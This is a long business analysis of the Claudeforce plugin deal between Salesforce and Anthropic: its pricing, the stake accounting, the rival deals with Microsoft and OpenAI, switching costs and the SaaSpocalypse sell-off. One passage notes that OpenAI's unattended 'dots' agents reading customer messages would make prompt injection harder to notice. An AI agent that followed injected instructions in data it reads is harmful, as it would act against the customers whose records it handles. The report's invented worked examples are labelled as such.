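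It is hard to prove that the plugin wins more deals. If it raised the share of deals won from 20% to 22%, a company would need to compare about 6,500 deals with the plugin and 6,500 without it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Many sales teams don't handle that many deals in a year.

Accuracy is much easier to test. If the plugin cut the share of wrong or missing updates from 10% to 5%, auditing about 430 updates per group would be enough to detect the change. The number would be somewhat higher in practice because each seller tends to repeat the same mistakes. A pilot with a few dozen sellers could collect that many updates in a few weeks.

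## Who pays whom, and who owns what

A company that uses Salesforce in Claude pays Salesforce for access to its records and pays Anthropic for the model that reads them. The two suppliers also pay each other, and Salesforce owns a small part of Anthropic.

| Who pays | Who receives | What for | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Salesforce | Seats, and access for software agents | No public price for the plugin |
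| Customer | Anthropic | Claude | Separate contract |
| Salesforce | Anthropic | Tokens | About $300 million expected in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Salesforce | CRM and Slack | Undisclosed |
| Salesforce | Anthropic | Shares | Stake worth about $5.1 billion at the end of July 2026 |

### Paying by the seat and paying by use

An employer that rents a seat pays the same whether the salesperson using it opens Salesforce twice a month or works in it all day. If the supplier charges by use, the bill depends on how much work the software does. Salesforce measures this in API calls, which are requests one program sends to another, and Anthropic measures it in tokens of text.

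Seats still matter to the plugin's pricing, so Apex Hours went a little too far in describing it as tied to API calls "rather than seats". Stokes told Nuñez that a customer's access to API calls grows with the edition of its user licences, so seats still determine how much an agent can do before the customer has to pay more. Sellers who stop using Salesforce's screens also still need seats, because Claude works through each seller's own Salesforce login, which requires a licence.

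Mike Spencer, a Salesforce finance executive, said in an August interview that both companies would charge for usage when a customer reads Salesforce data through Claude. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, Spencer also expected the integration to move customers to more expensive plans. Salesforce could therefore earn more as Claude becomes more popular, even without charging for Claude itself.

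Under a flat fee, Salesforce bears the cost if an agent makes ten requests where two would do. Charging by use moves that risk to the customer, who then pays for Claude's mistakes. Ozil's booking report and the invented Hartwell update each included a failed call. A buyer should ask whether refused calls are charged, and whether searching for an operation is charged as well as running it.

Stokes also told Nuñez that a seller with Claude uses Salesforce more than before, because they no longer have to click through it. Nuñez pointed out that this claim is self-interested, since Salesforce charges for the extra use. It could still be true, because a seller who used to check five deals in the morning may well ask Claude to check all forty.

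Since August, Salesforce has counted Headless 360 and Slackbot in Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, according to results published on the day of the Claudeforce announcement (Salesforce, 2026). Income from the Claude plugin could therefore appear as Agentforce growth, even though the customer is running Anthropic's agent, and outsiders can't tell how much of that growth comes from the plugin.

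### A worked example: a sales team of 100

The prices and quantities in this example are invented, because the companies have not published a price for the plugin and large customers negotiate their own rates.

An employer rents 100 Salesforce seats at $200 a month. Each seat includes 3,000 API calls a month, which the team can share, and extra calls cost $10 per thousand. Anthropic charges $20 a month for each Claude user plus $3 per million tokens that Claude reads and $15 per million that it writes.

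Each seller makes 20 requests a day on 20 working days, so the team makes 40,000 requests a month. An average request takes ten API calls, so the team makes 400,000 calls a month, 100,000 more than its seats include. Claude reads 40,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for an average request, and those tokens cost 15 cents, including 12 cents for reading.

The second column of figures shows what happens if every seller makes twice as many requests. The third shows what happens if the employer then cuts the team from 100 people to 80, but the total number of requests stays the same as in the second column.

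| Monthly cost | 100 sellers | 100 sellers, double use | 80 sellers, same total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce seats | $20,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Extra API calls | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,600 |
| Claude users | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Claude tokens | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| **Salesforce receives** | **$21,000** | **$25,000** | **$21,600** |
| **Anthropic receives** | **$8,000** | **$14,000** | **$13,600** |
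| **Total** | **$29,000** | **$39,000** | **$35,200** |

When use doubles, the total bill rises by about a third, but the charge for extra API calls becomes five times as large because the seats include only the first 300,000 calls. An employer that budgeted from a pilot with light use could easily miss this increase.

The employer might move to a higher edition, as Spencer expects customers to do. If that edition cost $240 a seat and included 10,000 calls, the heavy-use team of 100 would pay Salesforce $24,000 a month instead of $25,000 and no longer worry about extra calls. Salesforce would still receive $3,000 a month more than it did at the start, through a higher seat price rather than a usage charge.

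With 80 sellers, Salesforce loses $4,000 a month in seats compared with the original team and gains $4,600 from extra calls. Salesforce needs this outcome if AI lets customers employ fewer salespeople, but it depends on the invented price of a call. At $2 per thousand calls instead of $10, Salesforce would receive $17,120 from the smaller team, compared with $20,200 from the original one. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reported that Benioff was still describing customers' seats as "durable" in December.

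Anthropic's income in the example comes mostly from tokens, so it varies much more with use. According to Apex Hours, Stokes described the plugin's token consumption as "certainly not zero" but nowhere near that of software development. Coding agents are among the heaviest users of tokens, so consumption well below theirs could still be substantial. Apex Hours sensibly advised companies to measure a pilot group's consumption before signing an organisation-wide contract.

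### What the two companies pay each other

The Next Web put Salesforce's 2026 spending on tokens at $300 million. That is a small part of Salesforce's costs. The company spent $3.3 billion on research and development in the six months to July, so the token bill equals about 4.5% of a year's research and development spending at that rate.

It is also a single figure, which doesn't show how much Salesforce spends on Claude for its own engineers and how much for customers who use it inside Agentforce and Slack. The engineers' tokens are a software development cost that Salesforce can cut if they don't help. Spending on customers' tokens rises with sales, and Salesforce has to recover it in what it charges. Some of the money may also go through Amazon's Bedrock service.

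Neither company has published what Anthropic pays for CRM and Slack, but the sum is probably much smaller. If Anthropic had 10,000 employees and paid Salesforce $500 a month for each of them, both generous guesses, it would spend $60 million a year.

### The stake since 2023

Salesforce has invested in Anthropic since 2023 but doesn't publish the stake's value in dollars. It does report Anthropic's share of its strategic investments, which are its holdings in other technology companies. Anthropic made up about 22% of that $7.6 billion portfolio at the end of January 2026 and about 45% of an $11.3 billion portfolio at the end of July, so the stake's value rose from about $1.7 billion to about $5.1 billion.

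Salesforce attributes $3.0 billion of that increase to unrealised gains, meaning rises in the value of shares it hasn't sold. The remaining $0.4 billion or so is presumably new investment, since Salesforce took part in Anthropic's February funding round.

Nearly all the gain came at once. In its report for the quarter to April, Salesforce (2026) valued the whole portfolio at $7.8 billion, hardly more than in January. In May, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce scoffs at SaaSpocalypse fears with a crushing earnings beat*. At that valuation, a $5.1 billion stake is about 0.5% of Anthropic, so Salesforce is a very minor owner even though it invested early.

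Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The filing is unlikely to show exactly how much Salesforce owns, because US rules generally require a company to name only shareholders who own more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. The July figure therefore remains the best available estimate, and it reflects the price investors paid in spring.

### How a funding round becomes profit

A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so Salesforce has no daily price for them. It records such a holding at cost and changes the value only when it sees a transaction in the same or similar shares, or when the investment has lost value. Each change raises or lowers Salesforce's profit for that quarter. A funding round at a higher price can therefore add billions to profit without Salesforce selling a share or receiving any cash.

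Salesforce's Anthropic shares gained $2.7 billion in the quarter to July. Losses on other holdings reduced the portfolio's total gain to $2.6 billion, a figure that SiliconANGLE attributed to Anthropic alone. The effect is clearest in earnings per share, because the adjusted figure in the table includes investment gains but leaves out some costs, such as paying employees in shares.

| Earnings per share, quarter to July | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without investment gains |
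|---|---|---|---|
| Under US accounting rules | $1.96 | $4.29 | $1.86 |
| Adjusted | $2.91 | $5.90 | $3.37 |

Under the accounting rules, Salesforce's earnings per share more than doubled, but they would have fallen about 5% without the investment gains. The company's interest costs rose sharply over the same period. SiliconANGLE called the adjusted earnings "crushing" because analysts had expected $3.27 per share. Without the investment gains, Salesforce would have beaten that forecast by $0.10 instead of $2.63.

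The investment gains also explain most of the increase in Salesforce's earnings forecast. According to Wallstreetcn, the company raised its forecast of full-year adjusted earnings by about $2.60 a share. The gains it had just recorded were worth $2.53 a share.

Salesforce disclosed the effect on earnings per share in a note to its results and said that its forecasts assume no further change in the value of the portfolio. But a reader who saw only the headline figures could easily have credited the growth to Salesforce's software.

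Such gains are irregular. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the portfolio gained $6 million in the quarter to July 2025 and $263 million in the next. The figures in Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) suggest that it gained far less in the quarter to October 2026 than the $2.6 billion of the quarter before. Operating profit, which excludes investment gains, rose from $2.3 billion to about $2.7 billion between those two quarters, while net income fell from $3.5 billion to $2.0 billion.

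Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Salesforce will have to record the stake at the market price every quarter, so Anthropic's share price will affect Salesforce's profit even in quarters when Anthropic raises no money. If the stake were still worth $5.1 billion, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut Salesforce's adjusted earnings per share by about 49 cents, roughly a seventh of what it earned per share in the July quarter without investment gains.

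### Is the money going round in a circle?

Investors worry that circular deals can make demand look larger than it is. Suppose a software company invests $100 million in a start-up, which spends all of it on the software company's products. The software company reports $100 million in sales, and the start-up looks like a growing business with a famous backer. But no outside customer has paid anything, and if the software company stops investing, the sales stop.

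Salesforce is Anthropic's investor, customer and supplier. Navirum, a consultancy that helps financial firms use Salesforce, described the same three-way relationship in November and saw it as a strength. It said Salesforce backed Anthropic before most large companies had a budget for generative AI, because a decade of building its own AI had taught Salesforce where the value would be. Navirum isn't neutral, since it makes its money from work on Salesforce's products, but Salesforce did invest more than three years before Claudeforce, which supports part of Navirum's argument.

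The direction of the payments is a better defence. In the $100 million example, the investor's money comes back as its own sales. Here most of the money goes to Anthropic, because Salesforce pays it for both shares and tokens. Only what Anthropic spends on CRM and Slack comes back. Salesforce expects revenue of $46.25 billion to $46.4 billion this financial year, according to Xinhua. Even the generous guess of $60 million from Anthropic would be 0.13% of that, far too little to noticeably change Salesforce's sales figures.

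The charge has slightly more force on Anthropic's side, where Salesforce's $300 million for tokens counts as revenue, but that is probably no more than about 3% of Anthropic's total. If investors in May had paid 100 times annual revenue, which would be an extraordinary price, Anthropic's revenue would have been nearly $10 billion, and Salesforce's spending would have been about 3% of it. A lower multiple would mean higher revenue and a smaller percentage.

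Buying tokens to raise the value of its own stake would not make sense for Salesforce, because it owns only about half a percent of Anthropic. At a valuation of 50 times revenue, an extra dollar of annual spending would add $50 to Anthropic's value and about 26 cents to the value of Salesforce's stake. Salesforce would gain more than it spent only if investors valued Anthropic at more than about 190 times its revenue, and it would have to keep spending the dollar every year.

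The charge is more serious when it covers all of Anthropic's investors together. Several large technology companies both fund AI developers and do business with them. Each relationship may be small enough to dismiss, but together they could account for a large part of a developer's revenue. Salesforce's figures show that this one deal contributes very little to the problem, but they don't show how large the combined effect is.

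In the worked example, the whole $29,000 a month comes from a Claudeforce customer, an employer that owns no shares in Salesforce or Anthropic. If many such employers pay for the plugin and renew, the demand is real, regardless of what the two companies pay each other. Neither company has said how many do.

The stake's effect on reported profit is a stronger reason for caution than circular sales. Investment gains made up 43% of Salesforce's adjusted earnings per share in the July quarter. The gains came from the price investors paid for Anthropic's shares in May, and a lower price could reverse them.

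Some shareholders may also like the stake as insurance, because Anthropic might benefit if AI damages Salesforce's business. But the insurance is small. Salesforce's shares closed at $205.62 on the day of the announcement, which valued the company at about $169 billion. If AI wiped out a tenth of that, the Anthropic stake would have to become more than four times as valuable to make up for the loss.

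### What remains undisclosed

The most important missing term is whether the companies share revenue under Claudeforce. Anthropic might pay Salesforce a commission on Claude subscriptions that Salesforce's sales staff bring in, or Salesforce might give Anthropic part of what it earns from API calls. Separate contracts don't rule this out, because suppliers can bill a customer separately and still pay each other.

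A commission would give Salesforce's salespeople a reason to recommend Claude even when another model suited the customer better, and customers would need to consider this when weighing their advice. In the worked example, a 10% commission on Anthropic's income from a team of 100 would bring Salesforce $800 a month, almost as much as it earns from the team's extra API calls. The commission could easily be a stronger incentive than Salesforce's stake in Anthropic, since a single sale adds almost nothing to the value of half a percent of the company.

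The companies haven't disclosed whether Salesforce gets a discount on tokens or has promised to buy a minimum amount. A minimum would make the $300 million a weaker sign of demand, because Salesforce would have to pay for the tokens whether or not its engineers and customers used them. It would also give Salesforce a reason to keep Claude as the default after a cheaper model became available.

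## The matching deals with Microsoft and OpenAI

Twelve weeks after Claudeforce, Salesforce announced a similar partnership with Microsoft, and two weeks later another with OpenAI. The companies named these deals Copilotforce and ChatGPTforce, and each put a Salesforce plugin inside the partner's assistant. A seller can therefore use Copilot or ChatGPT instead of Claude to work on Salesforce records from outside Salesforce.

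Anthropic wasn't the first partner either. Salesforce had expanded its work with both OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce expands OpenAI, Anthropic partnerships, eyes Agentforce everywhere*. By 18 December, eight months before Claudeforce, Benioff was advertising a ChatGPT app that let salespeople ask for a live list of leads nobody had contacted, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce brings Agentforce Sales to ChatGPT*.

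Salesforce had a defensive reason to offer that app, according to *Salesforce launches Agentforce in ChatGPT to head off homegrown MCP servers*. Customers were building their own connections between AI models and their CRM, which gave Salesforce less control over how the data moved. More than 35 business software suppliers had launched ChatGPT integrations since OpenAI's developer conference that October.

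### Copilotforce

Microsoft and Salesforce announced Copilotforce on 17 November 2026 at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference. The main product is a plugin called Salesforce in Copilot. It entered public preview that day with at least 38 sales skills, according to overfeed.news' *Microsoft and Salesforce Launch Copilotforce, Tie Customer Data into Microsoft AI* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's announcement. Sellers can use it to review their pipeline, draft a follow-up after a call and update records.

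The permission model is close to the one in Claude. Salesforce decides which customer data a user can see and applies the business rules, while Microsoft applies its existing compliance controls to messages and documents. *微軟結盟Salesforce推Copilotforce 整合雙方AI與CRM資料* (葉, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that users have to manually confirm anything Copilot writes back to the CRM. A single task can fall under both companies' rules. For example, if Copilot drafts an email that mentions a discount, Salesforce's permissions determine whether Copilot could read the discount, and Microsoft's controls determine what happens to the email.

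The deal also covers Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meetings app. A Salesforce integration for Teams went to pilot customers, with an open beta due by the end of the year. Companies can also query data across Salesforce's Data 360 and Microsoft's OneLake without copying it from one to the other. The work to give Salesforce access to data in OneLake is finished, and access in the opposite direction is in preview.

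Unlike Anthropic in August, Microsoft named a pilot customer, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has given Copilot to more than 740,000 people but has 55,000 Salesforce users, so at most about one in 13 of its Copilot users could use the plugin. It is also helping to design and install the product for others, so it is a less independent judge than an ordinary customer.

Microsoft also competes with Salesforce through its own CRM, Dynamics 365. *Microsoft Dynamics 365 CRM skills for Copilot and agentic workflows* (Rajamohan, 2026) introduced 30 Copilot skills for Dynamics on 8 October. Three weeks later, *Dynamics 365 CX MCP Server* (Manchanda and Darbarwar, 2026) announced the general release of an MCP server for Dynamics sales data. Microsoft therefore had a finished connection to its own CRM before it launched a preview of one for Salesforce's. An earlier Microsoft assistant, Copilot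 for Sales, already worked with either CRM.

### ChatGPTforce

ChatGPTforce, announced on 2 December 2026, covers more kinds of work than the other two deals. Its plugin, Salesforce in ChatGPT, has skills for sales, marketing and revenue operations (pricing deals and getting quotes approved). Employees can speak their requests instead of typing them.

A marketer can describe a campaign's goal and have ChatGPT build targeted advertisements and check how they perform. Salesforce says ChatGPT can prepare a quote by combining product and pricing data with Slack discussions, then send it to whoever has to approve it. In August, that was still "coming soon" for Claude.

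ChatGPT administrators decide whether employees get the plugin and whether they may use it to change records, according to Business Quarter's *Salesforce brings CRM workflows into ChatGPT* (2026). Salesforce then applies the permissions and business rules of the employee's account, and the employee approves proposed changes.

The most distinctive part is OpenAI's dots, personal agents that keep working after a conversation ends. A seller could ask a dot to prepare for Thursday's meeting with Hartwell Foods, the invented customer from earlier examples. If Hartwell reports a serious fault on Wednesday night, the dot can add it to the briefing and send the new version through Slack. It checks with the seller when it needs a decision. Employees can also add dots to Slack channels and assign them work, much as they do with Claude Tag.

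This could be more useful than an assistant that waits for a question, since a seller may not know there is anything to ask. But the dot would read Hartwell's messages with nobody watching, which would make a prompt injection attack harder to notice.

The plugin was in beta at launch. Gadgets Magazine's *Salesforce and OpenAI Launch ChatGPTforce to Bring CRM into ChatGPT* (2026) described it as "available now", which fits a beta that customers can already use.

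This time Salesforce quoted an outside customer. Kevin Rooney, chief information officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, said that automated weekly reporting with ChatGPTforce saves more than 13,000 hours a year, or 250 a week. He said this the day Salesforce announced the partnership, so the figure is presumably a projection from a shorter period or from earlier versions. Rooney also said that one prompt found $24 million of live pipeline that deserved executives' time. Those deals were already in the CRM, and the prompt's value depends on how many of them the firm wins because of it.

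Under the OpenAI deal, companies can now use Data 360 to send OpenAI records of purchases and other customer actions, to improve the targeting of advertisements in ChatGPT. Claudeforce has no equivalent. A company that has reviewed the plugin's permissions still needs to review this data sharing separately, because it involves consumers' data and a different use of it.

### The three deals compared

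| | Claudeforce | Copilotforce | ChatGPTforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 26 August 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Assistant | Claude | Microsoft Copilot | ChatGPT |
| Work the plugin covers | Sales | Sales | Sales, marketing and revenue operations |
| Who acts | Claude, with the seller approving changes; Claude Tag in Slack | Copilot, with the user confirming changes | ChatGPT, with the user approving changes; dots for continuing work |
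| Plugin's status in early December | Beta | Public preview | Beta |
| What Salesforce uses the partner's models for | Default in Agentforce Vibes, Agentforce Coworker and Slackbot; an option in Agentforce | No use announced with the deal | An option in Agentforce; also Fin and Qualified; voice in Slackbot planned for early 2027 |

The largest difference, shown in the last row, is that Microsoft gives Salesforce a place to reach office workers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI also supply models for Salesforce's own products. OpenAI said that Salesforce would build more products with OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's lead in supplying models to Salesforce could shrink.

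### Why one server can work with several assistants

Before MCP provided a common standard, connecting three assistants to four business systems took up to 12 integrations. With MCP, each assistant and each system needs to support the standard once, for a total of seven implementations. A fourth assistant would add one more instead of four.

The Headless 360 server's four tools work the same way whichever model calls them. If ChatGPT tried to move the Hartwell deal to Negotiation without an economic buyer, it would send the same request as Claude, and Salesforce would refuse it under the same rule. Salesforce says the ChatGPT plugin uses its "new MCP server", which is most likely this one. That fits the September launch of AIforce, which Salesforce (2026) advertised for "any interface".

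Less of Claudeforce is therefore unique to Claude than the name suggests. The plugin's 37 sales skills consist mostly of written instructions, many of which another capable model could use. Copilot's plugin launched with almost the same number of skills. Salesforce may well have adapted one collection for both, although similar totals don't prove it. A skill written for one model can still work worse with another, so somebody has to test it again.

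The interactive pages that Claude generates have only a partial equivalent in ChatGPTforce, where employees build analytical web apps by describing them to OpenAI's Codex, and Tableau hosts the apps. Technology Decisions' *Salesforce and Anthropic announce expanded partnership* reported that Salesforce and Anthropic designed their plugin to use Claude's ability to generate these pages, as well as its reasoning and tool use.

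That leaves Claude's default positions in Salesforce's products and in Slack. They matter commercially because many people never change a default. They are also the easiest part of Claudeforce for Salesforce to reverse, unless the contract prevents it.

### What Salesforce and the AI companies could do to each other

Salesforce spends too little on Claude to give Anthropic much power over Salesforce's finances. If Anthropic raised its prices by half and Salesforce used as many tokens as before, a $300 million bill would grow by $150 million, or about 0.3% of Salesforce's expected revenue for the year. Salesforce could also send routine work to its own model, Koa, or to OpenAI's and Google's models, which it already offers.

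A sudden break with Anthropic would do more harm than a price rise. Salesforce would have to replace the model behind Slackbot and Coworker and test both again, and customers who built agents around Claude would have to do the same with theirs. Claude Tag has no substitute model, although Slack users could use dots or Slackbot for some of the work.

Anthropic could also compete directly by storing customer records itself. Its separate Sales plugin already handles some tasks without a CRM, but replacing Salesforce would take a dependable shared database, permissions for thousands of employees and years of each customer's history. Anthropic may find it easier to connect Claude equally well to Salesforce's competitors and let them compete on price.

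Microsoft was already a rival of Salesforce when they signed their deal. It could give Dynamics customers better Copilot skills, or give them skills sooner, and Salesforce would have little control over that. Salesforce signed anyway, probably because so many of its customers' employees already spend the day in Outlook and Teams.

Salesforce's power comes from the customer records it holds. Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT can all write a decent sales email, but they can't identify which Hartwell deal has stalled unless they can read the CRM or somebody pastes in the details. If Anthropic became a serious competitor, Salesforce could charge more for API calls, include fewer of them with each seat, or leave the most useful operations out of its MCP server.

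The existing controls on Salesforce's MCP servers, such as the fixed set of tools, apply to every assistant. There are good security reasons for them, but they also let Salesforce decide what an outside agent can do through its official connection.

For now, Salesforce is making access easier. It plans to let customers on a range of subscriptions connect outside agents, including Anthropic's and Microsoft's, without an extra connection charge, according to Business Quarter. Customers could still have to pay for API calls beyond their allowance, and Salesforce can change its pricing later. Blocking Claude completely would be much riskier, since the companies losing access would be Salesforce's own paying customers.

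Salesforce seems to be in the stronger position. It can now make three assistants compete with one another, and a customer who gives up on one can switch to another and keep the same records. The AI companies have some protection too, because competing CRMs can offer their own MCP servers, as Microsoft has done. But that helps Anthropic only with customers who are willing to leave Salesforce.

### What switching would cost a customer

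Changing assistants takes fairly little work because the records, permissions and validation rules stay in Salesforce. The employer mainly has to connect the new plugin, rewrite its own skills, check the security settings and retrain its staff. Replacing the CRM means cleaning and moving years of records, rebuilding the automations, and reconnecting every other program that uses the data.

The hypothetical sales team of 100 from the section on money pays Anthropic $6,000 a month for tokens and Salesforce $20,000 a month for seats. If Anthropic doubled its token prices, the employer would pay $6,000 more a month. It could move to another assistant that charges the old price, but the employer would then have to adapt ten skills of its own, each taking two days at $600 a day, and give each seller two hours of training at $60 an hour.

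Suppose Salesforce instead raises its seat price by 30%, which also adds $6,000 a month. Another CRM would charge the old price, but moving to it would cost $500,000.

| | Leave Claude | Leave Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price rise avoided | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| One-off cost of moving | $24,000 | $500,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | 4 months | Almost 7 years |

The migration cost is a guess and varies greatly between companies, but the gap would remain even if migration cost a quarter as much. An employer in this position can credibly threaten to leave Anthropic, but Salesforce can raise its price considerably before it makes sense for the employer to leave Salesforce. Ellison's warning about lock-in, prompted by Claude's place in Salesforce's products, therefore applies better to the database than to the model.

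AI could weaken that hold. Coding agents may make it much cheaper to move data and rebuild automations, and sellers who work in Claude would have fewer new screens to learn if their company changed CRMs. If the migration cost fell to $100,000, the employer would recover it in about 17 months. A buyer can prepare for either kind of move by keeping its own copies of the skills it writes, documenting its Salesforce automations, and testing a second assistant on the same tasks before renewing the first contract.

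## The SaaSpocalypse fear and Benioff's answer

Early in 2026, investors sold software shares heavily because they feared that AI would reduce companies' need for business software. Benioff replied in August that AI models need the customer records Salesforce holds. Salesforce kept growing through October and lost unusually little business in the summer. This counts against the most extreme version of the fear, but a slow loss of seats could take years to appear in its results.

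### Where the word came from

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 and added eleven free plugins on 30 January, each for one kind of office work, such as sales, finance, marketing or law. On 3 February, investors sold shares in companies whose products the plugins seemed to threaten. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, lost about 16% that day, and the online legal service LegalZoom lost almost 20%. Salesforce lost about 7%. Bloomberg put the total loss across software and financial companies at about $285 billion.

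Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, told Bloomberg that his desk called it the "SaaSpocalypse". Somebody may have used the word before, but it became common that week.

The plugins set off the worst day of selling, but software stocks were already falling. An S&P index of North American software companies had dropped 15% in January, its worst month since October 2008. The plugins were mostly written skills and connections to other programs, and a legal plugin like that can't replace Thomson Reuters' databases. Investors were probably more alarmed that a model developer had started to offer finished tools for particular professions, when they had expected it to supply models to the companies that make such tools.

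Salesforce in Claude is a plugin for the same application. Seven months after the sell-off, Salesforce was distributing its own product as the kind of plugin that had frightened its shareholders.

A share can lose a quarter of its value while the company's sales hold up, because the price depends on profits many years away. Suppose a business will earn *C* next year, its earnings will then grow at a rate *g* forever, and investors want a return of *r*. Its value is:

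*V = C / (r − g)*

If *r* is 10% and *g* is 5%, the business is worth 20 times next year's earnings. If investors lower their estimate of *g* to 3%, that multiple falls to 14.3, and the business is worth 29% less even though its current sales haven't changed. A falling share price therefore isn't evidence that customers are leaving, and one good quarter can't refute the fear.

### Three ways AI could hurt Salesforce

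The simplest threat is that customers employ fewer people. If Claude lets 80 sellers do the work of 100, the employer cancels 20 seats and keeps everything else. Salesforce then loses a fifth of its seat income from that customer, even though the customer is happy with the product.

Revenue alone might not show this. If a customer cuts its seats by 20% and Salesforce raises the price of the rest by 25%, the customer pays the same as before. The clearest sign would be a fall in the number of seats per customer at renewal, but Salesforce's headline results don't include seat numbers. The number of salespeople employed would be another clue. AI could also have the opposite effect, since some companies will hire more salespeople if it makes each one more profitable.

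Customers with good coding agents might also build their own replacements for the tools they now rent, which SiliconANGLE described as the main worry behind the fall in Salesforce's shares. A small customer would save little by doing this. At a hypothetical price of $200 per seat per month, 100 seats cost $240,000 a year, which would barely pay for one engineer to maintain a home-made CRM. A company with 5,000 seats would pay $12 million a year and could afford a whole team, but it would usually have many more automations to rebuild and far more to lose if the new system failed.

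If customers were building replacements, attrition (the business a supplier loses from existing customers) would rise, and the customers who left wouldn't buy a rival CRM. The threat could also hurt Salesforce before anyone leaves, because a customer with a convincing prototype can ask for a discount. Lower prices at renewal would therefore be an earlier sign than cancellations.

The slowest threat is that an AI assistant replaces Salesforce's user interface. A salesperson who works in Claude all day doesn't see Salesforce's screens, learn its layout or notice its new products. Over time the employer may think of Claude as the sales tool and Salesforce as the storage behind it. Salesforce would then have to compete on price with every other database Claude can read.

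Fewer logins and more API calls would show sellers moving to the assistant, but they wouldn't prove harm, because Salesforce is encouraging that move. The harm would appear later, if customers switched CRMs more often or paid less because their staff no longer cared which one they had. Nuñez called Claudeforce "a tacit acknowledgment" that business software may not need its own screens in the future. This is the only one of the three threats that Claudeforce could plausibly make worse.

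### What Benioff and Stokes answered

On the day of the announcement, Benioff told CNBC, according to TechRadar, "Frontier models depend on CRM. They don't replace it." He also told analysts that predictions about the end of software had been around for two quarters and that "none of them have come true for us".

The claim about dependence is right in one sense, since no assistant can know how a deal stands without reading the records. But that means only that Claude needs a customer database, which Salesforce's competitors also sell. Dependence also doesn't determine the number of seats. A company with 80 sellers depends on its CRM as much as one with 100 but pays for fewer licences.

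Benioff's strongest evidence was that nine of the ten leading AI companies use Salesforce and Slack, and that their combined spending on the two had risen 435% in a year. These companies could build their own CRM more easily than almost anyone. If they still prefer to rent one, an ordinary manufacturer is unlikely to do better by building its own.

The 435% increase is less impressive. Spending rose to 5.35 times its earlier level, which could happen if a company grew from 500 employees to 2,675 and bought the same software for each of them. AI developers have been among the fastest-growing companies in the world, so their spending is weak evidence about customers whose sales teams aren't growing. The amounts are probably also small. If each of the nine spent $60 million a year, the generous guess made earlier for Anthropic, the total would be about 1.2% of Salesforce's revenue.

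One of these customers, Anthropic, is an example of the interface threat. It pays for Salesforce's database, but Stokes told Nuñez that its staff use Salesforce almost entirely through Claude instead of Salesforce's own screens.

Stokes agreed that this would happen elsewhere but said it didn't matter. "The value of Salesforce is not in our UI itself," he told Nuñez. He said the value was in the data and in the years of business practices that customers have encoded as workflows. He also hoped that the plugin would do for office workers what Claude Code had done for programmers. In December, Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, made a similar point about all three assistant deals. According to Wheatley, she told reporters that the permissions and workflows companies had already set up carry over into the assistant.

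This is a good answer to the idea that customers will build their own replacements. A coding agent can produce a form for entering deals in an afternoon, but someone still has to find out why the company's approval process has eleven exceptions. It is a weaker answer to the loss of the interface. Customers own their data and can move it, and coding agents are making workflows cheaper to rebuild, so Salesforce keeps its position only as long as moving costs more than staying.

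| Argument | Fewer seats | Home-made replacements | Assistant takes over the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models depend on CRM | Doesn't address it | Partial answer, since a home-made database might do | Doesn't address it |
| Nine of ten AI companies are customers | Weak evidence, because these companies are growing so fast | Good evidence against it | Anthropic's own habits support the fear |
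| The value lies in data and workflows | Doesn't address it | Strong answer | Good answer only while switching stays expensive |

Salesforce has another defence against losing the interface because it owns Slack, which people already use all day. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at Valoir, told SiliconANGLE that agents "need somewhere to live" and that Slack is ideal for companies already built around it. She also warned that customers could be confused about whether Slack or Agentforce is the main home for their agents.

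Neither executive had much of an answer to the seat problem in August. In December, Benioff told analysts that seats were "durable", without giving a number. The better answer is that Salesforce can afford to lose some seats if it can charge for agents' use of its data.

### The July quarter and the jump on 27 August

Salesforce reported revenue of $11.35 billion for the quarter to July, up 11% from a year earlier. This beat the average forecast by about $19 million, or 0.2%. The company also raised its revenue forecast for the year by $200 million. According to Wallstreetcn, the increase included roughly $100 million from the existing business and $200 million from two companies Salesforce was about to buy, Contentful and Fin, less $100 million for exchange rates.

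The shares rose 13% to 14% in late trading that evening and closed the next day at $251.88, up 22.5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Salesforce Surges 22.5% as Cybersecurity Stocks Sweep the Top Gainers* (2026). That added about $38 billion to Salesforce's market value. An extra $100 million of sales can't be worth that much, so investors must have changed their minds about the longer term. In the formula above, raising *g* from 3% to 4.3% produces the same rise in value.

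Several analysts thought the change of mind was justified. Benzinga's *Salesforce’s Q2 Results Squash 'SaaSpocalypse' Fears* (2026) collected their notes:

- Verkhovski of BTIG called it "a narrative-changing quarter" and pointed to attrition near its historic low.
- DiFucci of Guggenheim Securities thought the results "went a long way" towards dispelling the fear.
- Berg of Needham considered Claudeforce itself "a meaningful counterpoint" to it.
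- VanVliet of Cantor Fitzgerald wrote that the arrangement "flips the dynamic", because it brings Salesforce's data inside Claude, where agents can act on it.

Low attrition is the most useful of these points because it bears directly on whether customers are replacing Salesforce. Verkhovski and DiFucci also noted that net new annual order value, roughly the yearly value of new business minus lost business, had grown at its fastest rate in four years.

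But attrition lags behind customers' decisions. A customer that decided in February 2026 to build its own CRM would normally keep paying until its contract ended. Benioff said in December that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts across all types of customer. Longer contracts make its income safer, but they also mean fewer customers can leave in any given year, so attrition could stay low for a while even if many were planning to leave.

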